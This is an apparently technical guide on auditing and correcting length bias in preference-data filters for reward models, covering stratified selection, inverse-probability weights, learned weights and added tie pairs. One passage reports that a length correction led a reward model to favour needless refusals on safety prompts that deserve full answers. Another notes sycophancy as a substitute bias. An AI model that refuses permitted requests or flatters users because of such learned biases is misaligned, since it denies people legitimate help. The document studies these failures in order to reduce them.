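Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference pairs, split into three bins by length gap. Scores within each bin are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is higher in bins where the chosen response is longer. The developer wants to keep 2,500 pairs and can either apply one threshold of 0.78 to the whole pool or take the top quarter of each bin.

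| Chosen response is | Pairs in pool | Mean score | Keep rate, one threshold | Pairs kept, one threshold | Pairs kept, top quarter of each bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 3,000 | −0.5 | 10.0% | 299 | 750 |
| Similar in length | 3,000 | 0 | 21.6% | 649 | 750 |
| Longer | 4,000 | 0.5 | 38.8% | 1,552 | 1,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.05 | 25.0% | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The share of pairs whose chosen response is longer rises from 40% to 62% with one threshold, but stays at 40% with a separate threshold in each bin.

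Whether one threshold or separate thresholds keep better data depends on why the scores differ between bins. If the scorer favors length regardless of quality, its scores are 0.5 too high in the last bin and 0.5 too low in the first. After subtracting these errors, the average quality of the kept pairs is 1.17 with one threshold and 1.27 with separate ones. If the scores reflect real quality, the averages are 1.43 with one threshold and 1.32 with separate ones, so stratifying makes the data worse. Human ratings of a few hundred pairs from each bin would help decide between the two explanations.

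Stratifying by length gap can also prevent the negative correlation between quality and length that a global threshold creates. When a filter scores pairs by $Q + 0.5L$, pairs in a narrow band of $L$ get almost the same bonus for length, so a threshold within the band selects on quality alone.

Some developers balance the label completely instead of restoring the pool's proportions. In *LitBench* (2025), a dataset of story pairs labelled by upvotes, the chosen story was initially longer in 65.25% of pairs. The developers sorted the pairs into 100 buckets by length difference and removed pairs until the distribution was symmetric. At that initial proportion, an even split requires removing at least 30% of the pairs. It also removes the voters' preference for longer stories, whether or not they had good reasons for it.

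Groups with equal counts can still differ in other ways. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that act as judges, has as many items in which the longer response won as items in which the shorter one did. In an earlier version, annotators were unanimous on 16% of the items in one group and 54% in the other. A judge that was good at close calls would have appeared to have a length bias.

The audit should determine which feature defines the strata. In data from a question-and-answer forum, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found that the longer of two answers won 52.9% of the time, while the one posted earlier won 67.3%. Balancing by length alone would have missed the stronger pattern in posting order.

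Stratifying by several features at once soon produces too many strata. Ten topics, five length bands and three languages give 150 combinations, or an average of 67 pairs each in a pool of 10,000. A developer can instead use all of these features to predict each pair's chance of passing the original filter, then divide the pool into ten strata by that prediction. The forum dataset uses a similar method, balancing its two classes within each tenth of a predicted probability and each three-year period.

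### Weighting by the inverse keep rate

Sometimes the developer has to work with an existing kept set. Inverse-probability weighting, a method from survey statistics, gives more weight to the kinds of pair that the filter usually removed. For a pair with features $f_i$, such as length gap and topic, let $\hat e(f_i)$ be the estimated probability that the filter keeps a pair with those features. The weights and the training loss are

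$$w_i = \frac{1}{\hat e(f_i)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{kept}} w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{kept}} w_i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on pair $i$. A logistic regression that predicts whether the filter kept each pair can supply $\hat e$. It should not use the filter's own score, because a threshold on that score decides the outcome exactly. Every kept pair would then have an estimated keep rate of 1, and the weights would change nothing.

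In the example with three bins, the 2,500 pairs kept by one threshold get weights of 10.0, 4.6 and 2.6, depending on their bin, which restore the pool's proportions of 30%, 30% and 40%. Weighting also makes the estimate of the loss noisier. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, is about 1,840, so the weighted pairs are roughly as informative as 1,840 unweighted ones.

The weights don't undo the selection within each bin. If the scorer's preference for length explains the different means, the kept pairs have average quality gaps of 1.76 in the shorter bin and 0.99 in the longer one, with or without weights. Length and quality therefore remain negatively correlated, and a model can still learn a preference for length through leakage. Stratified selection would give all three bins an average of 1.27, so it is better when the full pool is available.

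*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows how incomplete the correction can be. It examines an evaluation of models' written reasoning that counts only problems the model answered correctly. The measured rate was about 58% on those problems and 50.7% on all of them. The researchers used the number of steps in a problem to estimate the chance of a correct answer, which was 68% for one step and 30% for ten. Weighting by the inverse of this chance removed 23% of the gap, and a more flexible version removed 34%. Evidently, the number of steps did not capture everything that linked correctness to the measured rate. Similarly, weights based on length can't correct a shift in tone.

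Groups that the filter rarely keeps can receive very large weights. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026), which corrects inflation estimates based on a selected set of products, multiplies the weights by the overall keep rate and caps them at their 95th percentile. A cap makes training more stable but leaves the rarest groups underrepresented. In the invented audit record, the filter kept one of 60 requests for haiku. A weight of 60 would restore haiku requests' share of the total weight, but the model would still train on only one of them.

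The method fails for pairs that the filter never keeps, such as the one-word answers in the earlier example, because none are left to weight. The developer has to return some of those pairs to the training data or collect similar ones.

Weights may also have less effect on a large network than on a simple regression. A model that can learn to rank every training pair correctly may end up with similar rankings under many different weights. Driss and colleagues acknowledge that earlier evidence on reweighting is mixed.

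### Learning the weights

Weights can also replace the filter. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a simple rule that smoothly lowers a pair's influence as the bias score of its chosen response rises. This keeps every pair, but it also reduces the influence of pairs in which a biased-looking response deserved to win.

Driss and colleagues learn the weights from their effect on a small, trusted target set. Their method relies on metagradients, which measure how the target loss after training would change if each pair had slightly more weight. It works as follows:

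1. Give every pair a weight of 1.
2. Train the reward model on the weighted pairs for a segment of the run, usually 5–10% of it.
3. Compute the metagradient by differentiating the target loss through all the training steps in that segment.
4. Lower the weights of pairs that increase the target loss, raise the weights of pairs that reduce it, and set any negative weight to zero.
5. Repeat for the next segment, and make several passes through the data.

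If $\mathcal{A}(w)$ is the model that training produces with weights $w$, the update in step 4 is

$$w \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; w - \eta\,\nabla_w L_{\text{target}}(\mathcal{A}(w))\big)$$

Unlike TracIn and the other selection methods, this method recomputes its estimates after each change, so it can stop lowering the weights of long chosen responses when doing so no longer helps.

With the Arena pairs and target subjects from the length audit, learned weights gave a test loss of 0.578. The best selection method, TRAK with 90% of the pairs kept, gave 0.619, and training on all pairs equally gave 0.663. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 56%, 54% and 52% for the correct preference, so the improvement is modest but consistent with a better model. Learned weights also had the lowest loss on three other pools, by 0.025 to 0.033.

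Overfitting is the main danger. With a target set of 3,000 expert-level pairs, the first few updates to the full pool's weights lowered the test loss. Later updates raised it, even though the target loss kept falling. Overfitting is easy when 155,577 weights are fitted to 3,000 examples. Driss and colleagues used 100 separate examples to decide when to stop.

Another version computes each weight from text embeddings of the prompt and responses. It has 4,609 trainable parameters, performed about as well on a pool of 45,000 pairs, and can assign weights to pairs that were not in its training data. Weights learned with a 0.5B model improved reward models of up to 7B, so applying the method to larger models takes less compute.

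A target set does not need to include all the trusted data. In a test with 33,000 Arena pairs, Driss and colleagues used 250 target-domain pairs to learn the weights and added the rest to the ordinary training data. This gave a lower test loss than using all the trusted pairs for either purpose alone.

Learned weights copy the biases of the target set, so they need an audit too. The length audit by Driss and colleagues covered the three selection methods but not the learned weights. A developer can extend it by summing the weights of pairs instead of counting pairs. If pairs with a longer chosen response hold 70% of the total weight, the model trains on data skewed toward longer responses, even though no pair was removed.

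### Adding equally good pairs

The remedies so far change the influence of existing pairs. When the pool contains few examples that separate quality from a spurious feature, new pairs can supply them. Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual augmentation created such pairs by rewriting rejected responses, but it made reward models penalize some features too heavily.

Ties avoid teaching a preference in the opposite direction. A tie consists of two equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature, with the label assigned at random. If the model's reward margin between them is $m$, the average loss over the two possible labels is

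$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

This loss is lowest at $m = 0$, where the model has no preference. Its gradient's magnitude is proportional to $\tanh(|m|/2)$, which is 0.05 at a margin of 0.1 and 0.91 at a margin of 3, so ties on which the model already has almost no preference barely change it.

Moya and colleagues used this fact in *Selective Tie Learning*, published in October 2026. Their simpler version has four steps:

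1. Train a model with DPO on the original pairs.
2. Copy the chosen response from some of those pairs and change only the spurious feature in the copy.
3. Compute the trained model's implicit reward margin between the original and the copy.
4. Keep the ties with the largest absolute margins, and train a new model on the original pairs and these ties together.

A version that needs more compute uses gradients to estimate how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on the feature. It performed about as well as the margin rule on one language task and worse on the other.

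Both tasks used Llama-3.2-1B with 5,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 candidate ties. One resembled the hotel experiment described earlier. In the other, a safe response was preferred to an unsafe one, and the researchers usually inserted more emoji into the safe response. They tested the models on pairs where these correlations were absent or reversed.

| Test | Accuracy, 500 random ties | Accuracy, 500 largest-margin ties | Accuracy, all 2,000 ties |
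|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation absent | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emoji, correlation absent | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Emoji, correlation reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

Without ties, accuracy on the hotel task was 73.4% when the correlation was absent and 30.5% when it was reversed. The tests without the correlation matter because a model that had learned to prefer fewer emoji would do well on the reversed pairs but not on these. Selection used fewer ties but did not improve on the full set of 2,000, so its value depends on how much work it takes to make and train on more ties.

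Reducing reliance on a feature can lower accuracy where the feature still predicts the label. On emoji pairs like those in training, accuracy fell from 96.1% without ties to 92.6% with all of them, while on hotel pairs it hardly changed. With all the ties, a model trained from the original checkpoint reached 95.3% on the reversed hotel pairs, compared with 80.2% for one that continued from the DPO-trained model.

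The main difficulty is making ties for natural preference data. Removing emoji leaves a response's content intact, but shortening an explanation from 400 words to 200 probably doesn't. The developer has to know which feature to change and check that people find the two versions equally good. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties and how many to use.

### Filtering less or not at all

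A filter is worth correcting only if it helps. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on different fractions of the pairs in the SHP dataset, keeping those with the smallest implicit reward gaps. Total accuracy stayed between 0.698 and 0.711 as the fraction kept rose from 10% to 100%. On four of the five datasets they tested, including Anthropic's human preference data, training on all the pairs gave higher total accuracy than training on the selected 10%.

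DPO benefited more. Training on the selected tenth gave a higher length-controlled win rate than training on the full pool on three of four datasets, and nearly the same rate on the fourth. A filter's value depends on what the data is used to train, so a result for a language model doesn't justify using the same filter for a reward model.

Filtering can also cut total time by a smaller share than it cuts the data. On Skywork, scoring the pairs, selecting a tenth of them and training with DPO took 83 minutes, 34% less than the 126 minutes it took to train on all of them.

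If an aggressive filter barely beats a random control, the developer can return to the full pool and remove only clear faults, such as duplicates, empty responses and labels that a reliable answer key contradicts. Low-quality pairs will remain, so the developer needs to run the same training test on this pool as on any other filtered pool.

### How a correction can cause new problems

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated features, correcting only one makes the model rely more on another. It identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes for length.

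Correcting a filter's shift in one feature can increase its shift in another, even when the features are independent. Suppose a filter scores pairs by $Q + 0.5L + 0.5A$, where $A$ measures how much more the chosen response agrees with the user than the rejected one does. If all three features are independent and have standard deviations of 1, keeping the top 10% of pairs raises the average of $A$ by 0.72. Keeping the top 10% within narrow length bands instead removes the shift in length but raises the average of $A$ by 0.78. Length no longer helps a pair pass, so quality and agreement both have more influence on which pairs do.

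In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) traced a side effect of this kind to specific pairs. They wanted a reward model trained on Skywork to rely less on length and formatting, and measured this reliance with RM-Bench. In the benchmark's Easy comparisons, the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted, while in its Hard comparisons the wrong response is. They estimated how each training pair affected the loss on these comparisons, then calculated pair weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss.

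Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, and overall accuracy barely changed. But on the Easy comparisons for safety prompts that a model should answer, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The correction for length had removed evidence against needless refusals by reducing the weights of 2,112 pairs in which a full answer beat a much shorter refusal. Of these pairs, 27% had negative weights, which the researchers implemented by reversing the labels. Their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs.

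Resetting those weights to 1 cut the 44-point drop to 13 points without reducing the gain on Hard comparisons. Separate targets for each type of prompt almost eliminated the drop, but they reduced the gain on Hard comparisons to 10.2 points and increased the loss on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, from 1.4 points to 4.3. Applying the new weights and then counting how often refusals are chosen and rejected would have revealed the problem before training.

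Balancing can also remove information about quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues in which length balancing weakened the correlation between reward and length but lowered overall preference accuracy. The balancing also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. A request for a detailed plan may need a long answer, so a correction should match how length relates to quality on each kind of prompt, which may not mean an even split.

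### From audit finding to remedy

| Audit finding | Remedy to try first | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises with length, but independent quality ratings don't | Subtract the estimated effect of length, or select within length-gap bands | Agreement, confidence and other features that may replace length |
| The score and quality ratings both rise with length | Leave the score alone | Accuracy on pairs whose better response is shorter |
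| The mix of topics or languages changed | Keep the same fraction of each | Quality of the pairs from low-scoring groups |
| The average length gap is unchanged, but it correlates negatively with quality | Select within narrow length-gap bands | Number of pairs in each band |
| The kept set is fixed, and every group still has many pairs | Weight by the inverse keep rate | Effective sample size and largest weights |
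| A kind of pair has disappeared | Return removed pairs or collect new ones | Label errors in the returned pairs |
| Many features shifted, and a trusted target set is available | Learn the weights | Loss on separate examples, and biases of the target set |
| The pool has few counterexamples to a known spurious feature | Add ties | Whether people judge the two responses equally good |
| The filter does no better than a random control or the full pool | Remove only clear faults | Cost of training and effect of the remaining errors |
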